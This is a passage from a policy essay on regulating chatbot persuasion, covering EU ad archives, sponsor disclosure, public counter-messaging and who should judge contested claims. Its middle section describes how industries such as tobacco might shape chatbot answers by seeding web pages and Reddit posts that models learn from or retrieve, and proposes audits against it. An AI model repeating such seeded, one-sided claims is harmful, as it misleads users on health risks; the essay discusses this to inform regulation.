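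The EU opened a pilot of its own public archive of political ads on 12 October 2026, and its use is voluntary for now, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that the archive will also provide information on the role of AI. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that EU law has so far failed to reveal how well large platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems, and that the growing use of AI could worsen the online advertising market's problems.

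A chatbot archive could list each sponsor, the instructions it gave the chatbot, its spending and the number of conversations. It could also include a few invented examples of the chatbot's replies, since it could not publish private conversations. Counter-marketers would then know which arguments to answer and roughly how many people had heard them.

### When nobody pays for the answer

Disclosure, archives and levies are all designed for sponsors who give instructions or pay. A company may be able to influence a chatbot's answers without doing either, by filling the web with material that the model learns from or finds when it searches. STOP's *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online* describes how this could work for tobacco. The industry has spent decades publishing research, corporate pages and paid articles, often without making its involvement clear. A model that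 draws on this material may repeat a technically accurate claim about "reduced risk" and omit the harms.

Reddit is another credible route by which industry material could reach chatbots, because AI companies use its discussions as a source of authentic opinion. Reddit posts about nicotine pouches increased from 2019 to 2021, and more than half were favourable, but researchers find it hard to prove that the industry was behind such posts. STOP, a tobacco industry watchdog, writes that companies "may" be influencing AI content, but it cites no test that traced a chatbot's answer back to industry material and has not measured how much reaches chatbots through Reddit.

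The evidence about search engines is firmer. Marcon and Zenone (2025), in *The Public Health Perils of Search Engine Marketing*, report that sellers of unproven treatments have bought ads on searches such as "stage 4 cancer treatment". They add that people searching for help with alcohol may see information from Drinkaware, a British charity funded by the alcohol industry. These ads are separate from the AI answers that now often appear above them, but the same companies have the same reasons to influence both.

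Marcon and Zenone propose ranking sites with sound evidence first and banning such advertisements beside searches about life-threatening illness. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by checking who funded the studies its answers rely on and telling the reader. Researchers at the University of Bath have tested an AI tool that assesses tobacco claims, and STOP reports that the tool agreed closely with experts and worked much faster. Regulators could also audit the main chatbots by asking them the same questions about nicotine and tracing the sources they cite.

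### Who decides which message deserves help

Public support for anti-smoking messages rested on a finding that even the tobacco industry had trouble calling partisan. When the Surgeon General set up an advisory committee in 1962, he let health organisations and the industry's lobby strike any name from the list of candidates, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The ten members reviewed about 7,000 articles before reporting in 1964. The FCC could therefore base its ruling on their conclusions rather than its own opinion of smoking.

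Such a committee could not settle a dispute about values. If a government paid for answers to AI persuasion on contested political questions, it would be choosing a side, and it would be strongly tempted to use those answers against its critics. The end of the Tips From Former Smokers campaign shows that a new government can stop paying for a well-supported health message, and it could as easily pay for messages that suit it.

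Doing nothing also has political consequences, because if no one helps the poorer side, people will mostly hear from whoever can buy the most conversations or already owns the chatbot. The judges in the Banzhaf case made a similar point about airtime. The choice is between different ways of helping, some of which require far less judgement about what is true than others.

One approach is to give every side equal space, as Britain does with party broadcasts. Regulation 2024/900 exempts free space that the law gives candidates on equal terms. Nobody has to judge the messages, but a false claim gets as much space as a true one. Someone must still decide which parties qualify, and the approach doesn't cover issues that the parties ignore.

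Another option is to subsidise only answers about settled facts, such as when polling stations open or whether a product is addictive. The regulation also exempts official messages that are strictly about how to take part in an election. Election officials are well placed to answer questions about voting, though in some American states the official in charge may also be a candidate.

Disclosure and auditing requirements seem the most neutral because they can apply to every sponsor, including health agencies, but they too depend on someone's definition of a political message. Meta's systems let through 162 advertisements from Fidesz candidates and blocked a fact-checker's articles about Greenland. A regulator that set the definition would face the same disputes, though people could challenge its decisions in court.

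A panel chosen the way the Surgeon General's committee was could make some of these judgements for a public fund. But that committee took more than a year to answer one question, and a chatbot can produce a new claim in seconds. The panel would have to rule in advance on broad subjects, such as the safety of a vaccine, and leave individual replies to the writers. The writers would hold much of the power that the panel was meant to keep from partisans.
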